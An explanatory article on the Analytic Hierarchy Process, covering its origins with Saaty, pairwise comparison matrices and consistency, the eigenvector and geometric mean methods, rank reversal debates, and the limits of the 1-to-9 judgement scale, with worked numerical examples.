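# The Analytic Hierarchy Process: comparison scales, consistency checks and how many comparisons people can make reliably

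## What is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, and what does it ask people to judge?

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) is a method for making decisions that involve several criteria, some of which have no natural unit of measurement. The mathematician Thomas Saaty devised it in the early 1970s. Users break a decision into parts, compare the parts two at a time, and judge which of each pair is greater and how many times greater it is. A calculation then turns these judgements into numerical weights for the criteria and a ranking of the options. Cooper (2017), in *The Magic of the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP)*, cites a 2008 review which found that AHP and its later extension to networks had generated more publications than any other method of its kind.

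### A family chooses a school

*A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) includes an example in which Saaty's teenage son had to choose among three high schools, A, B and C. The family settled on six criteria: learning, friends, school life, vocational training, college preparation and music classes.

AHP arranges a decision like this in a hierarchy of levels. The goal, satisfaction with the school, is at the top, the six criteria are in the middle, and the three schools are at the bottom. People compare the items on one level with regard to an item on the level above. The family therefore compared the criteria with each other once, by their importance to the goal, and the schools six times, once under each criterion. Larger problems need more levels. A criterion can have sub-criteria below it, and a planning problem may have one level for the parties involved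 and another for their aims.

The separate comparisons matter because a school can be strong on one criterion and weak on another. Saaty's son and wife, who made the judgements after much debate, rated school B three times as good as school A for learning, but A nine times as good as B for vocational training. They rated all three schools equal for friends. They never had to say how much better one school was overall.

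The calculation gave school B an overall priority of 0.38, school A 0.37 and school C 0.25. A priority is the numerical weight AHP derives for an item, and the priorities of one set of items add up to 1. The son went to school A, which scored almost the same as B and was free, while B charged close to $1,600 a year. *Hierarchies and Priorities* (1980), the opening chapter of Saaty's first book on the method, adds that the son had preferred A and his mother B, and that neither had counted money as important. Cost was not one of the six criteria, so the hierarchy did not include the factor that decided the choice.

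### Where the method came from

Rozann Saaty (2017), in *A Personal View of the Development of the AHP*, traces her husband's interest in the problem to the 1960s, when he worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which conducted the American side of arms talks with the Soviet Union. Negotiators had to decide how many of one side's weapons equalled how many of the other's, but they had no way to quantify the considerations that decided most of these questions. Her husband headed a research team that included three Nobel Prize winners, but its models took so long to build that the talks had moved on by the time an answer was ready. According to Cooper, he wanted a method that people without technical training could use, and he started from how they ordinarily express the strength of a judgement.

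In his preface to *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1980), Saaty dated the theory to the autumn of 1971, when he was working on contingency planning for the US Department of Defense. Rozann Saaty points to a report he wrote in the early 1970s for the Logistics Management Institute, a think tank advising the Navy. He had to rank the Navy's war stock, "ranging from toilet seats to tanks". An appendix to the report already contained the table of paired ratios and the step of weighting and adding, but not the word "hierarchy". The first comprehensive publication was the 1977 paper. Wedley (2017) points out in *Saaty 1977* that this paper still didn't use the name "Analytic Hierarchy Process", which came a few years later.

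Early uses were mostly large public problems:

- In 1972 Saaty worked on a study of how to ration electricity among industries according to their contribution to national welfare.
- From 1973 he directed a transport study for Sudan, which INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes as a two-year project and an early success.
- By 1977 he had also worked with an admiral to improve the management of a US Navy unit.

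### Two questions for every pair

The basic step in AHP is the pairwise comparison, a judgement of how many times more important or preferable one item is than another. Wedley (2009), in *Fewer Comparisons*, splits this judgement into two questions, which item is greater and by how many times. The first answer also sets the lesser item as the unit, and the second expresses the greater item as a multiple of it. People often answer in words such as "weak" or "strong", and AHP assigns each phrase a number from 1 to 9.

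Each comparison question has to name the property being compared and be worded so that the better option gets the higher priority. *Hierarchies and Priorities* gives the example of choosing a holiday. If the question is which destination costs more, the most expensive one gets the highest priority, the reverse of what the traveller wants. The question should be which destination saves more money.

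A comparison matrix holds the answers. It is a table with one row and one column for each item, and each cell shows how many times greater the row item is than the column item. This is the family's matrix for the three schools under the criterion of learning:

| Learning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **B** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The second row shows that the family thought B three times as good as A and three times as good as C. The diagonal contains only ones because each school is as good as itself. The family needed only three judgements to fill the nine-cell table, because the other three cells off the diagonal are reciprocals of those judgements. If B is three times as good as A, then A is one third as good as B. In symbols, if a_ij is the entry for item i against item j, then a_ji = 1/a_ij.

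Reciprocity halves the number of comparisons by assuming that each reverse judgment would be the reciprocal of the original. But someone who calls B three times as good as A might, if asked the reverse question, call A half as good as B rather than a third. The usual form of AHP doesn't include the reverse question, so such discrepancies stay hidden. In his own chapter, Saaty treats the reciprocal rule as rational but not mandatory.

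### Consistency

Other discrepancies are visible in the matrix. Suppose someone likes apples twice as much as oranges, and oranges three times as much as bananas. They should then like apples 2 × 3 = 6 times as much as bananas. If they also say 6 when comparing apples and bananas directly, the three judgements agree. The priorities are then 0.6 for apples, 0.3 for oranges and 0.1 for bananas, and no other weights adding up to 1 reproduce all three ratios.

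A matrix is consistent when every indirect comparison agrees with the direct one, meaning that a_ik = a_ij × a_jk for all items i, j and k. Three items and the three comparisons among them form a triad, the smallest set that can be inconsistent, because two items yield only one judgement.

This requirement is stricter than getting the order right. If someone answers 4 for apples against bananas, the fruits stay in the same order, but the strengths of preference are no longer consistent with each other. Preferring bananas to apples would break the order as well.

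The family's judgements contain both kinds of fault. On learning, they rated B at three times C and C at twice A, which implies that B is six times A, but they rated it at only three times A. Their comparisons of the six criteria were much less consistent. They judged learning to be four times as important as friends, and friends seven times as important as school life, which implies that learning is 28 times as important as school life. Their direct answer was 3, and because the scale stops at 9, no permitted answer could have matched the implied value. They also judged friends to be three times as important as vocational training, which implies that learning is twelve times as important as vocational training, but they rated the two as equal when comparing them directly.

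Saaty expected such results. He built the method on the premise that people's feelings "remain inconsistent and intransitive" despite their best efforts, and that they have to set priorities anyway. AHP summarizes the discrepancies in a matrix in one number, the consistency ratio. The ratio for the criteria was high, and the family made its decision despite Saaty's protests.

### How many comparisons a decision takes

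A matrix for n items has n² cells. The n cells on the diagonal need no judgement, and half of the remaining n² − n cells are reciprocals of the other half. People therefore need to make n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair of items.

The minimum is far lower: n − 1 comparisons are enough to determine every priority, as long as they link all the items together. In the fruit example, the judgements "twice" and "three times" already give the result, so the third comparison isn't needed.

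| Items | Comparisons in full | Minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 28 |
| 15 | 105 | 14 | 91 |
| 21 | 210 | 20 | 190 |

The number of comparisons in a full set grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Tripling the list from 7 to 21 items multiplies the comparisons by ten.

These figures are for a single matrix, and a hierarchy contains several. Wedley (2009) counted the comparisons in a moderate problem with seven options and six criteria. The options require 21 comparisons under each criterion, or 126 in all, and the criteria require another 15, for a total of 141. With two questions per comparison, one person answers 282 questions, and a group of ten answers 2,820.

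Wedley also estimated how long the comparisons take. In his study, people who compared the distances of eight cities from Singapore took 17.3 minutes to make 28 comparisons, or 37 seconds each. In a 1997 experiment by Ido Millet, students who compared the areas of five shapes took about 35 seconds per comparison. At 36 seconds a comparison, the example would take each person 85 minutes, or ten people about 14 hours in total. A single matrix of 21 items would take just over two hours. Both timings come from tasks with a correct answer that people could see or look up on a globe. Weighing friends against vocational training may well take longer, especially in a group that has to agree.

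### Why AHP asks for more than the minimum

Magnitude estimation, an older technique from psychology, uses only the minimum number of comparisons. S. S. Stevens had people judge every item against one chosen standard, which gives a single column of the comparison matrix. The remaining entries are calculated from that column, so the matrix is always consistent. Saaty objected that this kind of consistency doesn't indicate how good the judgements are.

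His other reason was practical. A person who relies on only n − 1 judgements has to be sure of every one, and in most problems it is very hard to pick a set that deserves such confidence. In the fruit example, suppose the true ratios are 2, 3 and 6, but the person judges oranges against bananas as 5 instead of 3. With only the minimum two judgements, apples come out at ten times bananas, and the person has no sign of the error. If the person also compares apples with bananas directly and answers 6, the mismatch between 10 and 6 shows that something is wrong, and a compromise between them is closer to the truth than 10.

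A single triad cannot show which of its three judgements is wrong, but a larger matrix can. Among seven items, every judgement belongs to five triads, so one bad answer in an otherwise consistent matrix causes five clashes, while any other judgement is involved in at most one. The person can then reconsider the answer that stands out. Wedley describes the same benefit in terms of the matrix's columns, each of which is a separate estimate of all the ratios. The method averages these estimates and checks how closely they agree. Averaging reduces only errors that vary from one comparison to the next. Someone who overrates apples by the same factor every time will produce a perfectly consistent matrix with the wrong priorities.

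However, Wedley reported in 2009 that users frequently complain of "too many comparisons", and that they tire of the repetition and lose attention. He knew one AHP expert who had given up on comparisons and instead guessed the weights directly, adjusting them until they looked right. This saves a great deal of time but loses the cross-check that the extra comparisons provide.

In 1977, Saaty wrote that people judge small sets of items more consistently, but that large sets correspond better to reality because they contain more redundant information. He took seven items as a practical limit. Fatigue makes this trade-off harder, because respondents who have stopped paying attention add the kind of errors that the extra comparisons are meant to correct.

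## How do pairwise judgements become priorities and a ranking?

People who make more than the minimum number of comparisons nearly always contradict themselves, so no set of priorities can match all their answers. AHP therefore needs a rule for finding a compromise. Saaty chose the eigenvector method, and the main alternative is the geometric mean method. Another rule combines the priorities from each level of the hierarchy into an overall ranking. Researchers have argued about these rules since the 1980s.

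### The eigenvector method

Suppose first that the judgements are consistent and that the n items have true priorities w_1 to w_n. Every entry in the comparison matrix is then an exact ratio, a_ij = w_i / w_j. Multiplying an entry by the priority of its column item gives the priority of its row item, so a_ij × w_j = w_i. Each row has n entries, and adding up the products across row i gives:

a_i1 w_1 + a_i2 w_2 + … + a_in w_n = n w_i

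In matrix notation this is Aw = nw, where A is the comparison matrix and w is the column of priorities. If multiplying a column by a matrix only rescales it, the column is an eigenvector of the matrix and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The priorities are therefore an eigenvector of a consistent matrix, with eigenvalue n. In the fruit example, the row for apples gives 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is three times the priority of apples, 0.6.

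When judgements disagree, the products in a row differ from each other and no set of priorities satisfies Aw = nw. Saaty kept the form of the equation but replaced n with λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix:

Aw = λmax w

His reason was that a consistent matrix has one eigenvalue equal to n, while all the others are zero. Small changes to a matrix change its eigenvalues only slightly, so a nearly consistent matrix still has one eigenvalue, λmax, close to n, and the matching eigenvector stays close to the true priorities. The amount by which λmax exceeds n also measures inconsistency. *An Analysis of Rank Preservation and Reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Farkas and Rozsa, 1996) points out that the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of a positive matrix has only positive entries, so the calculation always gives usable weights.

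In the eigenvector equation, each product a_ij × w_j estimates item i's priority from its comparison with item j. The method makes every item's priority proportional to the average of its n estimates.

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, give another argument for the eigenvector, based on indirect comparisons. Squaring the matrix adds up the two-step comparisons between each pair of items, cubing it adds up the three-step comparisons, and so on. The row totals of each power give a set of priorities, and the average of these sets approaches the eigenvector as more powers are included. They conclude that for inconsistent judgements "only the eigenvector gives the correct ordering and priority values".

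### The geometric mean method

Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, credit the geometric mean method to Crawford and Williams, who published it in the 1980s. The method fits priorities to the judgements, which it treats as data with errors. The fit uses logarithms because the judgements are ratios. If the true ratio is 4, answers of 8 and 2 are both wrong by a factor of two, so their errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

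Write x_i for log w_i. The method looks for the values that minimize the sum, over all pairs, of the squared differences between the judgements and the fitted ratios:

Σ (log a_ij − x_i + x_j)²

Adding the same amount to every x leaves this sum unchanged, so the x's can be set to add up to zero. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each x_i is zero, which means that the differences in row i cancel out:

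Σ_j (log a_ij − x_i + x_j) = 0

Since the x's add up to zero, this simplifies to n x_i = Σ_j log a_ij. Each x_i is therefore the average of the logarithms in row i, and w_i is the geometric mean of that row:

w_i = (a_i1 × a_i2 × … × a_in)^(1/n)

Dividing each result by their total makes the priorities add up to 1.

### One matrix worked both ways

Suppose someone compares four items and gives these answers:

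| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Item 2** | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Item 3** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Item 4** | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The answers agree on the order of the items but not on the ratios. Item 1 is rated three times item 2, and item 2 is rated five times item 4. Together these imply that item 1 is 15 times item 4, but the direct answer is 7.

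The geometric mean method multiplies the four entries in each row and takes the fourth root. Finding the eigenvector takes more work and can be done by repeated multiplication. Dividing the row totals (15, 8.33, 4.75 and 1.68) by their sum gives starting values of 0.504, 0.280, 0.160 and 0.056. Multiplying the matrix by these values and rescaling the result to add up to 1 gives 0.558, 0.246, 0.140 and 0.056. After a few more rounds the values stop changing, and the factor by which the matrix multiplies them before rescaling settles at λmax, about 4.067.

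| | Row product | Fourth root | Geometric mean priority | Eigenvector priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item 1** | 84 | 3.027 | 0.553 | 0.555 |
| **Item 2** | 3.333 | 1.351 | 0.247 | 0.246 |
| **Item 3** | 0.375 | 0.783 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| **Item 4** | 0.0095 | 0.312 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

With both methods, item 1 comes out about 9.7 times as important as item 4. This ratio is a compromise between the direct judgement of 7 and the larger values implied by the other comparisons.

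### The dispute between the two methods

The geometric mean does use indirect comparisons, although Saaty and colleagues object that it ignores them when judgements are inconsistent and so can produce the wrong order. The formula for each item uses only that item's own row, but the ratio of two priorities uses two rows and equals the geometric mean of all the two-step routes between the items. In the example, item 1 is 15 times item 4 by way of item 2 and 12 times by way of item 3. The direct answer of 7 counts twice, once with each item as its own intermediate step. The geometric mean of 7, 7, 15 and 12 is 9.69, which is the ratio the method gives.

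Longer routes lead to the same result. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) describes a proof that uses spanning trees, the smallest sets of comparisons that link all the items. Each spanning tree determines a full set of priorities, and the geometric mean of all these sets is the least-squares solution. For four items there are 16 spanning trees. Both methods therefore use indirect comparisons but average them differently.

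One argument for the geometric mean is that its priorities do not depend on whether people are asked how many times more important or how many times less important each item is. If someone answers the second question with the exact reciprocal of every answer to the first, the resulting scores should be the reciprocals of the original priorities. The geometric mean always gives this result, but the eigenvector may not if there are at least four items and the judgements are inconsistent, because the ordinary average of two numbers is not the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. In the four-item example, reversing the question changes the eigenvector priorities from 0.555, 0.246, 0.141 and 0.057 to 0.551, 0.247, 0.145 and 0.057. The geometric mean priorities lie almost exactly halfway between these two sets. *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (2022) found the same pattern,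 especially at low inconsistency, in a simulation with three million random matrices for each size from four to nine items.

Jonathan Barzilai took the strongest position against the eigenvector method. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella report that he regards it as a mathematical error. According to *Important Facts and Observations about Pairwise Comparisons* (Koczkodaj, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2016), he proved that the geometric mean is the only method that meets a set of basic consistency requirements.

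Later work added conditions that the geometric mean satisfies and the eigenvector method can violate. *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (2019) considers what happens when a person raises one judgement in an item's favour. The item shouldn't lose priority or fall behind an item it previously matched or beat. The eigenvector method can break both rules, though the paper's simulations show that this is unusual even in very inconsistent matrices.

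Mazurek and Calvo found another violation in a real case. Astronauts compared 20 capabilities of a planned space station in lunar orbit, marking only which of each pair was more important or that the two were equal. NASA's procedure coded each preference as 2 and each tie as 1. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the capabilities and replaced every 2 with a 6, which strengthens all the preferences equally. Under the eigenvector method, trash removal went from slightly ahead of a table (0.163 against 0.162) to behind it (0.137 against 0.147). They proved that this can't happen with the geometric mean, because raising every judgement to the same power raises every row's geometric mean to that power too, so their order stays the same. In this case the geometric mean gives the two capabilities equal priority with either number, while their order under the eigenvector method depends on which arbitrary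 number represents a preference.

In most cases the choice of method matters little. For three items the two methods give identical priorities, and in the four-item example they differ by at most about 0.002. Even for the family's comparisons of six school criteria, which were far from consistent, no weight changes by more than 0.01. *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* (Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada, 2020) derives a limit on the gap between the two sets of priorities that depends on how inconsistent the matrix is. Koczkodaj and colleagues also describe a test on a million matrices that refuted the claim that the eigenvector approximates the judgements better. They add that neither method gives the best fit when errors are measured on the original scale instead of in logarithms.

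The geometric mean therefore has the stronger formal case. It is easier to calculate, and its results don't depend on whether people are asked how much more or how much less important one item is than another. But the choice of method changes the decision only when the options are almost tied.

### When priorities contradict the stated strengths

Another objection applies to both methods. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, argue that priorities should at least preserve the order of the answers, which they call the condition of order preservation. If a person prefers one item to another, the preferred item should get a higher priority. If the person also says that this preference is stronger than the preference between two other items, the ratio of priorities should be larger for the first pair.

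In their example, a person compares five options in words. Option 4 beats option 5 "very strongly", which AHP converts to 7, and option 1 beats option 4 "strongly", which becomes 5. The full matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| **Option 2** | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| **Option 3** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| **Option 4** | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 7 |
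| **Option 5** | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1 |

The eigenvector priorities are 0.426, 0.281, 0.165, 0.101 and 0.027. Option 1's priority is 4.2 times option 4's, and option 4's is only 3.7 times option 5's. This reverses the order of the judgements, which rated option 4's advantage over option 5 as the stronger of the two. The matrix easily passes Saaty's consistency test, so the user would get no warning. Yet other weights, 0.385, 0.275, 0.195, 0.125 and 0.020, preserve the order of every judgement.

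Bana e Costa and Vansnick note that the criticism applies to any method that doesn't guarantee the condition. The geometric mean fails on the same example, with ratios of 4.3 and 3.8.

Saaty and colleagues reply that the condition always holds for consistent judgements. They argue that for inconsistent ones it depends only on the direct answers and leaves out indirect evidence that may point the other way. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, also blame inconsistent judgements and not the eigenvector. Bana e Costa and Vansnick's own third example, which uses Saaty's comparisons of seven countries' national incomes, gives this reply some support. The eigenvector came very close to the real figures even though it violated the condition five times.

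Respecting the order can also make the priorities fit the numerical judgements less closely. In the five-option example, the alternative weights make option 1 more than 19 times as good as option 5, although the person's answer translates to 9. Measured by squared differences in logarithms, these weights fit the ten judgements about 70 percent worse than the geometric mean does. Whether this matters depends on how seriously one takes the numbers. If "very strongly" means only "more than strongly", the order is all the information the person gave, and priorities that reverse it are hard to defend. *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a compromise, a procedure that finds the priorities with the fewest violations of the order.

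An option can even get a lower priority than one the person judged to be worse. In an example by Ishizaka and Siraj, a person says that option b is twice as good as option a, but a gets a priority of 0.341 and b only 0.313. This happens because the person also judged a to be four times as good as a third option, e, but b only equal to e. When e is removed, b gets 0.421 and a gets 0.344. The geometric mean method produces the same reversal. It is therefore immune to changes in the set of options only when the judgements are consistent, although Koczkodaj and colleagues call it immune.

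### Combining priorities down the hierarchy

A single matrix ranks items on one property. To rank options on several criteria, AHP multiplies each option's priority under a criterion by the weight of that criterion and adds up the results. This table shows the calculation for the three schools in the family's decision:

| Criterion | Weight | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
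| Learning | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Friends | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| School life | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Vocational training | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| College preparation | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Music classes | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| **Overall** | | **0.37** | **0.38** | **0.25** |

School B gets 0.32 × 0.59 = 0.19, half of its total, from learning. School A makes up almost all of the difference through vocational training and music.

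In a hierarchy with more levels, a sub-criterion's overall weight is its priority among its siblings multiplied by the weight of the criterion above it. If learning had a sub-criterion called "teachers" with a priority of 0.5, its overall weight would be 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16.

This procedure assumes that people can weigh the criteria without knowing which options they will compare. The most persistent criticism of AHP concerns this assumption, which Saaty called the principle of hierarchic composition.

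### How a copy can reverse a ranking

In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding an option can change the order of the existing ones, which is known as rank reversal. Their example has three equally weighted criteria and three options, A, B and C. Ishizaka and Siraj work through it with these scores:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall, three options | Overall, with copy |
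|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| **B** | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| **D (copy of B)** | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Under each criterion, AHP divides the scores by their total so that the priorities add up to 1. B gets 9/11 on the first criterion, 1/11 on the second and 9/18 on the third, so it wins narrowly with an average of 0.47. If option D, which is identical to B, is then added, A leads B by 0.37 to 0.29, even though D brings no new information about A or B and nobody has changed a judgement.

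The ranking reverses because the copy raises the totals unevenly. On the first criterion, where B is strong, the total rises from 11 to 20, so B's share falls from 0.82 to 0.45. On the second, where A is strong, the total rises from 11 to 12, so A's share falls from 0.82 to 0.75. Before the copy was added, a point on the first criterion counted as much as a point on the second; afterwards it counts only 60 percent as much, although the official weights are still equal.

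This reversal comes from adding up priorities across criteria. The scores give exact ratios, so the judgements are consistent. Farkas and Rozsa therefore distinguish this kind of reversal from the kind caused by inconsistent judgements within one matrix.

### Dyer's criticism and the replies

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concluded from such problems that AHP's rankings are "arbitrary". He attributed this to hierarchic composition. If the value of a point on each criterion depends on which options are present, nobody can sensibly set the weights without looking at the options. Dyer proposed to repair AHP with multiattribute utility theory, in which people set the weights by trading off specified changes on one criterion against changes on another.

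Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas, two supporters of AHP, had already criticized Belton and Gear's example because the new option was an exact copy of an old one. According to Peng, Liu and Wu, Dyer answered this criticism in a 1990 paper with a near copy that scores 8, 1 and 8, slightly worse than B on two criteria and equal on the third. Adding it still puts A ahead of B, by 0.37 to 0.30, so excluding exact copies doesn't solve the problem. Harker and Vargas responded in *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer* (1990), which Ishizaka and Siraj list among the works that defend rank reversal with real-life examples.

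Saaty accepted that reversals happen but argued that they can be legitimate. His favourite illustration came from a 1974 paper by Corbin and Marley. A woman in a small town slightly prefers the first of two hats. The shop assistant then finds a copy of it, and the woman buys the second hat instead, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty and colleagues conclude that copies can reduce an option's value, and that no theorem can require the ranking to stay the same in every case.

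The woman's choice shows that some reversals are reasonable, but it doesn't justify the one in Belton and Gear's example. She changes her mind because she cares about being unique, whereas AHP's calculation produces the reversal whether or not the person cares about uniqueness, and its size depends on how the scores happen to add up. A buyer comparing delivery vans would have no reason to mark one down because the dealer has two of them. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that rank reversal doesn't invalidate the method, but users need to identify the situations it suits.

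Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, rejects the evidence for a different reason. He argues that priorities are estimates, not fixed values, so one shouldn't draw conclusions from small differences between them. A lead of 0.47 to 0.45 is too small to mean much. But after the copy is added, A leads by 0.08, and none of that change comes from errors in judgement.

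### The proposed remedies

Belton and Gear suggested dividing the scores under each criterion by the best score instead of by the total. AHP users call this the ideal mode, and the original procedure the distributive mode. In the example, B gets 1, 1/9 and 1, for a total of 2.11, and A gets 1/9, 1 and 8/9, for a total of 2. Adding a copy of B changes none of these numbers, so B still ranks first.

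The ideal mode protects the ranking only while the best score under each criterion stays the same. Saaty and Vargas demonstrated this in 1984 with a new option that matched an existing one on two criteria and outscored every option on the third. The ranking here would also change if a new option matched B on the second and third criteria but scored 12 on the first. B's total would fall to 1.86 and A's only to 1.97, so A would overtake B.

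Saaty and colleagues avoid this by fixing the standard when the first set of options is complete. Later options can then score more than 1. This keeps the existing order, but the result now depends on which options were in the first set. B beats A if the standard is fixed before the new option is added, but A beats B if someone starts again with all four options.

Belton and Gear responded to the 1984 counterexample by changing the criterion weights whenever the set of options changes. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) also links the weights to the way the scores are divided. In the original example, the totals for the three criteria grow by factors of 20/11, 12/11 and 27/18 when the copy is added. Multiplying the weights by these factors exactly cancels the effect of the copy and puts B back in front. Ishizaka and Siraj object that this contradicts AHP's principle that the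 weights are independent of the options. That is true, but Dyer was attacking that principle.

Another remedy is to multiply priorities instead of adding them. An option's overall score is the product of its priorities, each raised to the power of its criterion's weight. Dividing all the scores under one criterion by a new total changes every option's overall score by the same factor, so it can't affect the order. In the example, B's scores multiply to 81 and A's to 72, with or without the copy.

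In this multiplicative version, the ranking depends only on how options compare with each other, and differences on a more important criterion have more effect. An option that is twice as good as another on a criterion gains a factor of 1.62 if the weight is 0.7 and only 1.23 if it is 0.3. Saaty and colleagues call this version absurd because a priority of 0.5 becomes 0.81 when raised to the power of 0.3 but only 0.62 when raised to 0.7, so the less important criterion appears to contribute more. This objection is weak because it is based on a single option's priority, which doesn't determine the ranking by itself.

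Their other objection, which Vargas made in 1997, is stronger. When criteria share a unit, adding is clearly right. Suppose project X earns $1 million in one market and $9 million in another, while project Y earns $5 million in each. Both earn $10 million in total. The additive method rates them equal if the markets get weights of 0.3 and 0.7, their shares of total earnings. With the same weights, the multiplicative method puts Y ahead because it favours balanced options over uneven ones. However, the additive method is right here only because the weights come from the options' own earnings. This again supports Dyer's point that one can't set the weights independently.

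Ishizaka and Siraj summarize the usual advice, which comes from Millet and Saaty and from Forman and Gass. The distributive mode suits decisions in which the set of options won't change, or in which the presence of other options should matter. The ideal mode suits decisions in which options may be added or removed and shouldn't affect each other. The leading AHP programs let the user choose either mode. According to Saaty and colleagues, the two modes usually give the same ranking, except when some options are copies or near copies of others.

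The choice can still change the ranking in a close case. In the family's decision, the distributive mode puts school B ahead of school A by 0.38 to 0.37, and the ideal mode widens the lead to 0.39 against 0.34. Multiplication puts A ahead by 0.37 to 0.33 because B is so weak in vocational training and music.

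## Does the 1-to-9 scale record what people mean?

When people answer in words, a fixed table converts "strongly more important" to 5 and "extremely more important" to 9. The accuracy of the priorities depends on how well these numbers match what people mean.

### The scale and Saaty's reasons for it

Goepel (2018), in *Comparison of Judgment Scales of the Analytical Hierarchy Process*, gives Saaty's table in its 2008 wording:

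| Value | Phrase | Saaty's explanation, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal importance | Both contribute equally to the objective |
| 2 | Weak or slight | |
| 3 | Moderate importance | Experience and judgement slightly favour one |
| 4 | Moderate plus | |
| 5 | Strong importance | Experience and judgement strongly favour one |
| 6 | Strong plus | |
| 7 | Very strong or demonstrated importance | Practice has shown its dominance |
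| 8 | Very, very strong | |
| 9 | Extreme importance | The evidence is of the highest possible order |

The wording of the scale varies. *Evaluating scales for pairwise comparisons* (Cavallo and Ishizaka, 2022) reproduces a version in which 3 stands for "weakly more important" and 9 for "absolutely more important". The other version uses the same numbers but describes 3 as "moderately" more important, which doesn't mean the same thing as "weakly" in ordinary English.

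One of Saaty's three reasons for the scale came from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the smallest increase a person notices is a fixed proportion of the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 can just tell about 1,050 grams from 1,000. Gustav Fechner concluded that sensation rises by equal steps when the stimulus rises by equal factors. Saaty took the sensation at the first noticeable step as the unit, so the sensation is twice as large at the second step, three times as large at the third, and so on, which gives the whole numbers.

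The second reason was that people can only compare things of similar magnitude. They can't usefully say, for example, how many times larger Mount Everest is than a football. Saaty made this one of his axioms and advised users to sort very different items into separate groups, so that no ratio within a group needs to go far beyond 9. The third reason was that people can tell apart only a limited number of grades. The scale's five main phrases and the four compromises between them make nine grades, which is within the psychologist George Miller's range of seven plus or minus two.

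The argument from psychophysics is the weakest of the three, because Weber's law, on which it rests, also supports a quite different scale. Vrolijk and Huizingh (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Scale Sensitivity in the AHP*, note that Freerk Lootsma used the law to justify a scale on which the gaps between grades keep widening. Saaty's numbers count steps in sensation, whereas Lootsma's follow the stimulus, which grows by the same factor at each step. Saaty's own tests of AHP fit his derivation badly, because he compared people's judgements with real distances and national incomes, which are stimuli. If the judgements had counted steps in sensation, they should have matched the logarithms of those figures rather than the figures themselves.

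### Answers the scale does not allow

Suppose someone thinks that A is four times as important as B, and B five times as important as C. A should then be 20 times as important as C, but the highest permitted answer is 9. If the first two answers are whole numbers from 1 to 9, this problem arises in 58 of the 81 possible combinations, because their product is above 9.

The upper limit of 9 also limits the priority an item can get. If one item gets a 9 against every other item and the others are all equal, its priority is 9/(n + 8), where n is the number of items. That is 90 percent for two items, 60 percent for seven and 50 percent for ten. So with more than ten criteria, a person who rates one "extremely" more important than each of the others, which are equal, still gives it less than half the total weight. Goepel proposes an adaptive scale whose upper limit rises with the number of items,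 so that such a criterion always gets 90 percent.

The gaps between the whole numbers cause a second problem. A person's true priorities for three items might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ratios of first to second, second to third and first to third are then 1.67, 1.5 and 2.5, and none of them is on the scale. The person could answer 2, 2 and 3, which is inconsistent because the first two answers imply that the third should be 2 × 2 = 4. The answers 2, 1 and 2 are consistent, but they erase the difference between the second and third items.

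Only about one in 70,000 possible four-item matrices on the 1-to-9 scale is fully consistent. The scale has 17 values, nine whole numbers and eight reciprocals, and four items need six comparisons, so there are 17^6 = 24,137,569 possible matrices. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) cites a count of 343 consistent ones. A direct count gives 353, which barely changes the rate. When the priorities in a consistent matrix are ranked from largest to smallest, each must be a whole-number multiple of the next one down, and the largest can be at most nine times the smallest. This allows 44 patterns of priorities, which can be assigned to the four items in 353 ways.

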